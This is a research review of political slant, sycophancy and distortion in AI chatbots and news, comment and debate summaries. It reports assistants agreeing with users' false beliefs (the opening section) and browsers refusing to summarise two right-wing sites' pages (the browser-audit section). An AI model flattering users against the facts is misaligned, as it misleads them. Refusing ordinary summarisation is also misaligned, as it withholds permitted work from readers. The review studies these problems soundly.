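Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the views its user has expressed or implied. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so preference training makes the model more likely to agree with its users. *Position* cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which assistants trained on human feedback gave inaccurate answers to agree with users' false beliefs.

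A resident who writes "Surely this closure will kill the shops?" may therefore get a gloomier answer than a neighbour who asks what the closure would do. If supporters and opponents of the closure each get their own view back, the answers could look balanced on average even though hardly anyone reads a balanced one. An audit that uses neutral questions and a fresh account will miss this. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own testing found its models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations also have more of the user's opinions to agree with.

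### What each way of measuring slant misses

Many researchers have given models political quizzes such as the Political Compass, which require an answer from a fixed list. These quizzes are cheap and easy to repeat, but few people use a chatbot that way. Some models also refuse to answer, as Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly did in the Brookings test. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which makes models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, drops refusals from its rankings, so a model that refuses the most contentious comparisons is ranked only on the rest.

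Researchers can compare a model's answers with opinion polls to see whose views they resemble. In the best-known early example, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to language models. One model trained on human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. Models trained this way tended to resemble liberal, better-educated and richer Americans, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*. The researchers warned developers not to treat matching the polls as a target, because the majority can be wrong and a model might reproduce the majority's prejudices.

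Later work has changed how to read these results. Ceron and colleagues' findings on Olmo 3 suggest that human feedback is not the only source of the slant. Researchers have also found that a model's multiple-choice answers often differ from its open-ended answers.

To test models on things people really ask for, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 3,916 writing requests in chatbot logs, such as "write a blog about". They combined these with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings, then ran 636,000 of the resulting prompts on eight models from late 2024.

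When prompts were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Some of these issues, such as domestic violence, draw near-universal agreement, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, which divide Americans. When a user asked for a positive or negative text, the models usually complied, though less readily when the requested stance was further from their default.

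On 17 of the 20 issues where the team could compare the models with American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On 10 of the 20, they were more extreme than the voters of either party. These issues may not be typical of American politics, and the voter data came from volunteers on a website. The test covers only writing requests, so people who want information may get different answers.

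Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers, as Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The respondents compared answers in pairs, making about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and rated the answers as better.

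The team repeated the survey in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They rated Grok furthest to the left, a few weeks after it had called itself "MechaHitler". He also found that language models often disagree with people about which answers are slanted, which is a problem for the many tests that use models as graders.

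Asking readers can reveal bias in the answers they see, but readers are unlikely to notice an argument that is missing from every answer. If no answer mentions wheelchair access, supporters and opponents of the street closure may agree that the answers are fair.

### Tests of 2026 models

For the Post's test, published in June 2026, Schaul reused Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent.

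Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for unequal treatment that shows only when answers are compared. They paired subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked each model to argue for and against both. Another model then judged whether the two answers differed in framing, for example whether only one included caveats. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote 497 words against Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

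| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Post test) | Consistency of framing across paired subjects (higher is more equal) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Gemini scores far above GPT-5.5 in the Post's test but only slightly above it in the framing test, where Grok does worst despite a middling result in the Post's. The results can differ because a model can mention both sides every time and still describe one more favourably.

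Phan and colleagues' scores measure how unequally a model treats two sides, but not which side it favours. Some pairs are also debatable, since different answers about two religions could reflect real differences between the religions. GPT-5.5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, although the ranking held up with other graders.

The team also showed that a developer can reduce this kind of slant with fairly little training. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced framing and useful answers. Its framing score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, higher than that of any commercial model they tested.

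A left-right scale can miss other biases. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) asked models how they would change proposed US federal regulations and compared the replies with comments that people and organisations had submitted. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched a human comment. Most models agreed most with government bodies, in one case with 68 per cent of their claims, and least with labour unions, in one case with 26 per cent. The models' comments were broad and rarely drew on personal experience. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. So a model that gives left-wing answers on same-sex marriage may still omit what a union would say about a workplace rule.

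### Accuracy, test format or slant?

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argued that the format of the Post's test had produced much of the result. The writer repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing one condition at a time. The figures are the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
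|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions were those on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view or few Democrats hold the supposedly left-wing one. One asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and it is hard to defend counting a "no" as left-wing.

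The critic's results show that the 80 per cent figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. But Gemini gave both sides 93 per cent of the time under the same 30-word limit, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. Brief answers are also realistic, because many people read only a few lines above their search results.

A milder slant also remained after the changes. Under stricter scoring, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers in the last condition showed at least some preference for the left, even though most gave right-leaning arguments serious attention. The figure for Claude was 29.5 per cent. One reason for caution is that the graders were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the critic checked samples by hand.

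The other objection is that accurate answers will sometimes sound left-wing. Answers that reflect the scientific consensus on climate change, or the evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, will contradict what many Republicans believe. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this objection in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained models only to score true statements above false ones, and the models also came to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones.

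This explanation works less well for questions that facts can't settle. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose mostly questions of that kind, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and even Democrats saw a slant in the answers. In Fulay and colleagues' experiments, the left-leaning effect was strong on climate and labour unions but weak or reversed on the death penalty. Training for truthfulness therefore doesn't explain well why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued for abolition in the Post's test. Accuracy probably accounts for part of the measured slant, and more of it on climate than on the death penalty.

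### Do different models share the same opinions?

Chatbots that cite different pages about a Senate race may still express much the same opinions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79 per cent of pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

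Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will look alike. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

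Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Others compared it to things such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. The effective number of comparisons, a measure of variety, was 6.2 across all answers but only 1.9 among those that offered a single metaphor. The researchers could increase the variety by changing the prompt, which suggests that the models had not entirely lost the rarer ideas.

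Metaphors are weak evidence about politics, but *IssueBench* compares models' political stances more directly. It found that eight models took nearly the same mix of stances. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the two least similar models were 0.02 apart on average. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to China's government. So a user who switched chatbots in late 2024 would usually have got much the same opinions. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 in the Post's test suggests that the choice of product mattered more by mid-2026, at least for short answers.

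## Do AI summaries slant the news they condense?

Slant is easier to study in news summaries than in a chatbot's own answers, because researchers can compare each summary with the original article. Readers can get these summaries easily, since Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet can all summarize the page they have open.

### How a summary can mislead without a false sentence

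Suppose a local paper publishes this short report:

> The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars for six months from May. Pollution on the street broke the legal limit on 41 days last year. "We are poisoning children on their way to school," said councillor Ana Ruiz. The traders' association said a survey of its members pointed to a 20 per cent fall in sales. Two disabled residents told the meeting that they could not reach the pharmacy without a car.

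One browser might summarise it like this:

> The council will close Mill Street to cars for six months, after pollution broke the legal limit on 41 days last year. Some traders have raised concerns.

Another might produce this:

> Mill Street shops face a 20 per cent fall in sales when the council closes the road to cars in May. Disabled residents say they will lose access to the pharmacy. Similar schemes have divided other towns.

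An editor could defend every sentence in both summaries, yet the closure looks sensible in the first and reckless in the second. The first leaves out the disabled residents, and the second leaves out the pollution. The emphasis differs, because each opens with a different side's best fact. The tone changes too, since neither keeps the councillor's anger and "raised concerns" makes a 20 per cent loss sound minor. The second summary adds context about other towns that the reporter never wrote. It also omits that the 20 per cent figure came from the traders' own survey, so a reader would take it for an independent forecast.

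Checking each sentence against the article would reveal the added context and perhaps the lost attribution, but it would miss the omissions and find no errors in the first summary.

### What three browsers did to 13,777 articles

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large audit of these browser features. They collected political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in all three browsers and requested the default summary. They ended up with 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

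GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and checked them against the article. In an average summary, the article fully supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The other 14.7 per cent contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

The researchers read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 that the article contradicted or did not fully support. The largest group, 51 sentences, had attribution errors. In one case, a single activist had predicted that about 200 immigration agents would carry out dawn raids in Chicago, and the summary credited the details to "rights advocates and local officials". Another 37 sentences overstated what the article implied, and 19 added accurate background that was not in the article. Some errors came from changing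 a word or two. One article said Donald Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, and the summary said he had made none. Only nine sentences, about 1 per cent of those checked, were pure invention, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained a made-up claim.

GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. About 31 per cent of the slanted articles received a more neutral summary. The study's headline figure for neutral articles that gained a slant is 2.6 per cent, but 94.7 per cent of neutral articles kept a neutral summary, which leaves 5.3 per cent. The lower figure appears to be an average of the leftward and rightward rates. Even at the 5.3 per cent rate, a typical browser softened the slant of about 1,650 articles and added a slant to about 440.

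Anger fell more than slant did. Some 56 per cent of articles that expressed anger got a calmer summary.

| | Original articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported by the article | – | 88.3% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| Texts rated ideologically neutral | 60.8% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| Texts rated free of anger | 40.5% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Pro-Republican articles softened | – | 53% | 40% | 31% |
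| Anti-Republican articles softened | – | 24% | 24% | 20% |

The effect of summarising depends on the browser and the subject. Comet left the overall mix of neutral and slanted texts almost unchanged, while Edge nearly doubled the share of texts without anger. On immigration, the browsers softened 36 per cent of right-leaning articles and 16 per cent of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they softened 45 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones.

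These figures do not include two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. These refusals affect the sites' readers more than any change of tone would.

### Why pro-Republican articles lost more of their slant

The browsers softened 41.2 per cent of the articles favourable to Republicans but 22.6 per cent of those hostile to them. The rates for articles about Democrats were nearly the same, at 34.9 per cent for favourable articles and 33.3 per cent for hostile ones.

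To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They concluded that summaries lose praise more easily than criticism. Writers often praise a party through upbeat framing or a one-sided choice of quotations, and a summary can easily drop both. Criticism is more often the substance of the article. They also found that articles hostile to Republicans tended to focus almost entirely on that criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. In the full sample, 27 per cent of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while only 14 per cent of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

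If the only cause were that summaries lose praise more easily than criticism, they should have softened pro-Democratic articles more than anti-Democratic ones, but the difference was small. The point about side themes explains this, because it gives a reason why summaries also easily lose criticism of Democrats. Together, the two explanations fit the numbers reasonably well, though 20 articles is a small sample.

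Neither explains Edge's results, since all three browsers summarised the same articles. Comet described one article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Trump, while Edge described it as discussing whether Trump was responsible. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but instead called them "neutral" for 6.6 per cent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 per cent of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers accept that Edge may have a real bias here.

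The overall balance of coverage changed less than the gap suggests. The original articles included about five hostile to Republicans for every favourable one. Edge's summaries raised that ratio to about seven to one. In Chrome and Comet it stayed close to five to one, partly because some summaries of other articles gained a pro-Republican tone.

### Can a model measure slant?

All of these results on slant depend on GPT-5.2's labels. On a test set of 25 articles and their summaries, its ideology ratings matched a human annotator's 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (79 per cent). Most disagreements were only one step apart on the scale, but a one-step difference is enough for an article to count as softened.

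Random labelling errors can also inflate the measured softening. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a neutral article as left-leaning but labels its summary correctly, the summary seems to have removed a slant. If it mislabelled 5.3 per cent of neutral articles, the same share that seemed to gain a slant when summarised, these errors could account for only about a quarter of the measured softening.

Another problem is that the labelling instructions required GPT-5.2 to ignore the ideology of views that a text only quotes or describes. A column calling a policy cruel would count as slanted, while a summary reporting that the columnist calls the policy cruel could count as neutral. Some of the softening may therefore be only careful attribution that leaves the argument intact.

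*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. The researchers had nine models label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right, with equal numbers of each, and compared the answers with labels from the media-rating company AllSides. Random guessing would match about a third of the labels. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48 per cent, and all the commercial models chose "centre" too often.

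The same models then summarised 1,000 other articles, and Gemini 3 Pro classified the slant of each summary. When told simply to be faithful, the commercial models produced summaries whose slant matched the article's label 41 to 44 per cent of the time. Gemini also matched fewer than half of the labels when it read full articles, so the low rates may reflect slant that it failed to detect rather than slant that the summaries removed.

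The models' responses to requests for deliberately slanted summaries are better evidence of a pull towards the centre. When the models were asked for right-leaning summaries, Gemini classified 83 per cent of Grok 4's as right-leaning, compared with 61 per cent of Claude's, 32 per cent of DeepSeek's and no more than 17 per cent for any of the four smaller open models. The commercial models did better when asked for left-leaning text, with 95 per cent for Grok and 52 per cent for DeepSeek. Gemini classified most of the failures as centrist and very few as leaning the opposite way. It could evidently recognise right-leaning text when Grok wrote it, so poor judgement by Gemini can't fully explain the other models' low scores.

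Kennedy and colleagues suspect that cautious safety training causes this pull. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. The pull is also compatible with the left-leaning answers models give to political questions, because a model has to choose an argument when asked for its own answer but can describe somebody else's when asked for a summary.

### Is a calmer summary a better one?

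Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which partisan news increased hostility towards the other party and negative news drove people away from politics. Someone who would stop reading an angry article may finish a calm summary of it. The summaries were also easier to follow than the originals for about 80 per cent of the unclear articles.

But anger can be informative, as when Councillor Ruiz's remark about poisoning children tells readers how serious she thinks the problem is. "Ruiz accused the council of poisoning children" would keep her point without adopting her tone, while "Ruiz raised air quality issues" would lose it. On this view, a good summary can drop the reporter's loaded adjectives but should keep what people claimed and how strongly they claimed it. Edge's "discusses whether" doesn't do this, because it turns an argument into an open question. The audit's scores can't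 separate dropping loaded adjectives from weakening people's claims, so nobody knows how much of the measured change was a loss.

Obvious slant also serves as a warning. If the traders' association publishes an angry article about Mill Street that never mentions pollution, most readers will guess it is one-sided. A calm summary of the same article would still leave out the pollution, but it would look impartial.

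Summaries may weaken dissenting views within an outlet the most. The browsers softened 62 per cent of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42 per cent in centrist ones. A conservative columnist is therefore more likely to sound neutral in summary when writing for a liberal newspaper than for a centrist one. This might be because the outlet's name influences the summaries, or because such columnists write more mildly in the first place.

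Condensing an article can also make it more alarming. About 12 per cent of articles that expressed no fear received a summary that did, usually because the summary dropped hedges and background. The cable channel MSNBC spent 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive promised "dividend checks" from federal budget cuts, and quoted both sides, but the summaries opened by saying the payments would almost certainly not happen. Summaries of another article started with a fire breaking out, although the article itself opened with firefighters bringing it under control.

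### Why the broadcasters' audits found more errors

In February 2025 the BBC reported significant problems in 51 per cent of the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The problems included missing context and opinions presented as facts. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the broadcaster had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not that much.

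The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions that audiences had asked. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants.

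The assistants did worse on contested questions than on simple ones. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40 per cent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

Some of the errors changed the tone of a dispute. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio sketch as a factual source.

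These results look much worse than those for summaries, in which five sentences out of six are fully supported. The main reason is that the assistants had a harder task. A model summarising a page in a browser is given one article, while an assistant answering a question has to find pages, decide which are current and combine them. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope. A model summarising that week's news would be unlikely to make this mistake. Sourcing, the assistants' biggest weakness, is also much less of a problem when there is only one source.

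The studies also count problems differently. The broadcasters report the share of answers with a problem, while Xia and colleagues report the share of sentences. Their 90 hand-checked summaries contained 19 sentences that contradicted the article, so up to 21 per cent of those summaries included a contradiction, close to the 20 per cent of assistants' answers with significant accuracy problems. Across the full audit, 58 per cent of Comet's summaries, 75 per cent of Edge's and 88 per cent of Chrome's had at least one sentence that was not fully supported. Many of these faults were trivial, such as a plural in place of a singular, and the broadcasters' journalists might not have called them significant. Still, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of product is probably smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

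The broadcasters' method may have raised their numbers. Each question asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it gave the assistants an extra chance to cite the wrong thing. The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. As journalists, though, they could notice missing context, which the browser audit's sentence check could not detect.

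The assistants are also improving. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months, and the share that seriously confused opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. The browser summaries are more recent. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the NPR and NewsGuard test, which supports the same conclusion. In one question, the testers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six caught the error. But rejecting a false claim is easier than giving a fair account of whether Orbán is a dictator.

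### Can a model rewrite news for the other side?

If models soften news, publishers might use them to win over readers who distrust an outlet's politics. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this in two experiments with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal channel. From 20 headlines with subheadings, they chose the ten that a group of conservatives had trusted least.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words in headlines with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism". Each of 176 conservatives read a random mix of original and altered headlines. The changes made no measurable difference to how much they trusted the headlines, whether they thought a headline told the whole story, or how open they were to its point of view. A separate group who saw both versions side by side rated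 the milder ones as slightly less biased, but people reading the news normally see only one version.

In the second experiment, the model was allowed to rephrase whole sentences in a "conservative communication style". The order described as "a license to discriminate" became one "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time the 176 conservatives found the rewritten headlines less biased, more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the argument. The 172 liberals didn't mind the changes and trusted the new versions slightly more.

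The researchers also asked language models to predict the results. They gave each model the profile of a real participant, including age, gender, race and trust in the media, and asked it to answer as that person. All six OpenAI models they tried wrongly predicted that swapping words would work, and overestimated how much less biased the fuller rewrites would seem. The table shows the average change in conservatives' ratings in the second experiment, on seven-point scales. The simulated ratings come from o3-mini.

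| Effect of rewriting on conservatives | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias against conservatives | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trust in the headline | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Headline tells the whole story | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Openness to the point of view | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The models were also wrong about who would respond. They predicted the largest effects among people with a strong political identity, but identity made no difference among real readers, and those who trusted the media least responded most. Three of the models also predicted that liberals would react badly. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 made some of the largest overestimates. A newsroom that tested its rewrites on simulated readers could therefore approve changes that have no effect on real ones.

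The gains among real readers were modest, and the rewrites may have been less accurate. When other conservatives compared the originals with the fuller rewrites, they judged 38 per cent of the time that a factual claim had changed. For example, the original subheading under the civil rights headline said the White House was making it easier for businesses to discriminate, while the new one said it "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discrimination. The rewrite added a harmless-sounding purpose and turned an accusation into a possibility. Feroz and Kunst found that the effects held after they adjusted for raters' judgments of how similar in meaning each pair was. Even so, "debiasing" is a generous term for this, because the instructions asked for a style that suits one side.

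The experiments covered ten unusually divisive headlines from one outlet, and participants never read the articles. The experiments did not test a conservative outlet's headlines rewritten for liberals. Feroz and Kunst also warn that the technique could make false stories more acceptable, and recommend using it only on material that someone has already checked.

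## What happens to minority opinions when a model summarises many voices?

A model that summarises thousands of comments has to represent them fairly, as it would a single news article. It also has to choose whose opinions to include, and most people's will be left out.

US federal agencies must invite public comments whenever they propose a regulation, and courts expect them to answer the significant ones. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies and note that at least seven agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents meet to discuss a policy, need somebody to sum up the discussion as it goes along and write a report at the end. Parliaments publish transcripts of their debates, but few citizens read them, so a summary may be the only version most people see.

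Commenters can lose some influence when a summary leaves them out. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the parts of regulations that agencies later changed or added. Agencies had taken wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments matched to changed provisions and from 26 per cent of those matched to new ones.

### Three ways to fill five bullet points

Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to close Mill Street to cars, and each makes one argument. Seventy support the closure, 20 are traders who oppose it, and 10 are disabled residents who need to drive to the pharmacy. The supporters make five different arguments, each in 11 to 18 comments. The traders are split evenly between lost sales and deliveries, and the disabled residents between distance and parking. The council wants a summary in five points.

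| How to choose the five points | Supporters | Traders | Disabled residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most frequent arguments | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to each group's size | 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| One point for every group, the rest by size | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the summary includes only the most frequent arguments, all of its points come from supporters, even though 30 of the 100 residents raised objections. The result also depends on how the council groups the arguments. If all 20 traders had written about lost sales, that would have been the most frequent argument.

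Under the proportional rule, the supporters are due 3.5 points, the traders 1 and the disabled residents 0.5, so rounding determines whether the summary mentions the pharmacy. Giving every group a point protects the disabled residents, but it would also give a point to one resident with an eccentric theory about traffic, and five points soon run out if there are many such groups. The best rule depends on what the council thinks fairness requires.

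A model told only to summarise the comments has no stated rule for choosing among them, so researchers have to work out from its summaries which opinions it tends to keep.

### Models sort the same comments differently

Counting arguments requires sorting the comments first, and the choice of model affects the result. For *When Models Disagree* (2026), Najera, Moon and colleagues gave four models 1,260 public comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models correctly identified whether a commenter supported or opposed the rule 91 to 96 per cent of the time. But when they also had to name each comment's main argument in a word or two, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4 per cent of the comments. Mistral Medium sorted the comments into 137 themes on average, and GPT-5.4 into 237.

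Some of this disagreement is harmless. When a convenience store worker warned that the rule would leave shops with spoiled food, the models' labels included "small store burden", "inventory waste" and "small business impact", all of which are reasonable. But an official who saw only a tally of themes would learn about food waste from one model and about small businesses from another.

Using categories written by people doesn't solve the problem either. When the models had to choose from 17 categories drawn up by nutrition researchers, they all agreed on 29.9 per cent of the comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. Neither a person nor a model can place an argument that fits none of the 17 categories.

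One person also labelled 40 comments, then looked at the models' labels and changed 21 of the labels. In nine cases, the new label expressed an idea that none of the models had initially produced. One annotator is too few to show that people read comments better than models do, but the result suggests that an official could learn more by rereading comments with several models' labels as prompts than by accepting one model's tally.

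### Two kinds of minority opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether summaries leave out minority opinions. For a dataset called DeliberationBank, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans to write down their opinions, with 300 answering each of ten questions. Five questions offered two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

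Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Having people check every summary against every opinion would have been impractical, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict the human ratings. They used it to score summaries by 18 other models from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

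To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about the effects of the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

One definition counted participants as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans, even if they had written something quite common. One of them, for example, was unsure about the tariffs and wanted more data.

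The other definition was statistical. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the 10 per cent of answers least like their nearest neighbours. On tariffs, it did this separately for people who expected good effects, bad effects or neither, so it found unusual reasoning rather than unpopular conclusions. One person it picked out thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race.

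Few people both felt outnumbered and wrote something unusual. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people who answered the tariff question did both, compared with about 12 expected by chance, so the two evidently have little to do with each other.

Neither definition reliably covers a small group whose members make the same objection. If thirty residents write similar comments about wheelchair access, the software may flag none of them because each comment closely resembles the others. The residents may also assume that most people agree with them. DeliberationBank therefore provides better evidence about isolated opinions than about organised minorities.

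### How large is the gap?

The table shows how much lower the minority's average score was for how well the summaries represented their opinions.

| Group compared with everyone else | Tariffs | AI in people's lives | All ten original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who felt they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | – |
| People with statistically unusual answers | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
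| People picked at random | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001 |

One point on the human raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale. The largest gap, 0.08 for people who felt outnumbered on tariffs, is therefore about two thirds of a point. The average gap for unusual answers across the ten questions is less than a third of a point. The tariff gap is about as large as the 0.07 difference in overall quality between the best of the 18 models and the worst, which was tiny.

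The judge's predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, much better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20. But the judge still explains only about a quarter of the variation in ratings, so its score for any one person is unreliable. Random errors mostly cancel out when the researchers average over hundreds of people, which is why the randomly chosen groups show almost no gap.

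Errors that depend on how people write don't cancel out. If the judge gives low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions regardless of what the summary contains, minority opinions will appear poorly represented even when a summary represents them well. Comparing random groups can't detect this bias. A better check would be to see whether, among the 4,500 human raters, those who wrote unusual opinions gave the summaries lower ratings themselves.

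Still, the gap for unusual answers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so it's probably real but modest, and switching models would do little to close it. Some gap is unavoidable, because no short summary of 1,000 answers could reasonably include details such as one participant's use of AI to help brew kombucha. Models wrote all the summaries, so the study can't show whether a civil servant would have left out fewer minority opinions.

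### Who drops out of a parliamentary summary

In a parliament, it also matters who made each argument. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in all. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped translating its transcripts.

Common measures of summary quality are poor at detecting a missing speaker. The researchers invented a debate between three people about spending money on doughnuts. A summary that left out one of the three scored 0.71 on a standard measure, while a faithful paraphrase that included them all scored only 0.62. The researchers therefore had another model read each real summary and write down what it attributed to each speaker, then compared the result with the original speech. A speaker had dropped out if the summary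 attributed nothing to them. Three experts checked a sample of these reconstructions and found 96 per cent accurate.

Speaking order had the largest effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle. Only GPT-5 showed little bias of this kind. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference.

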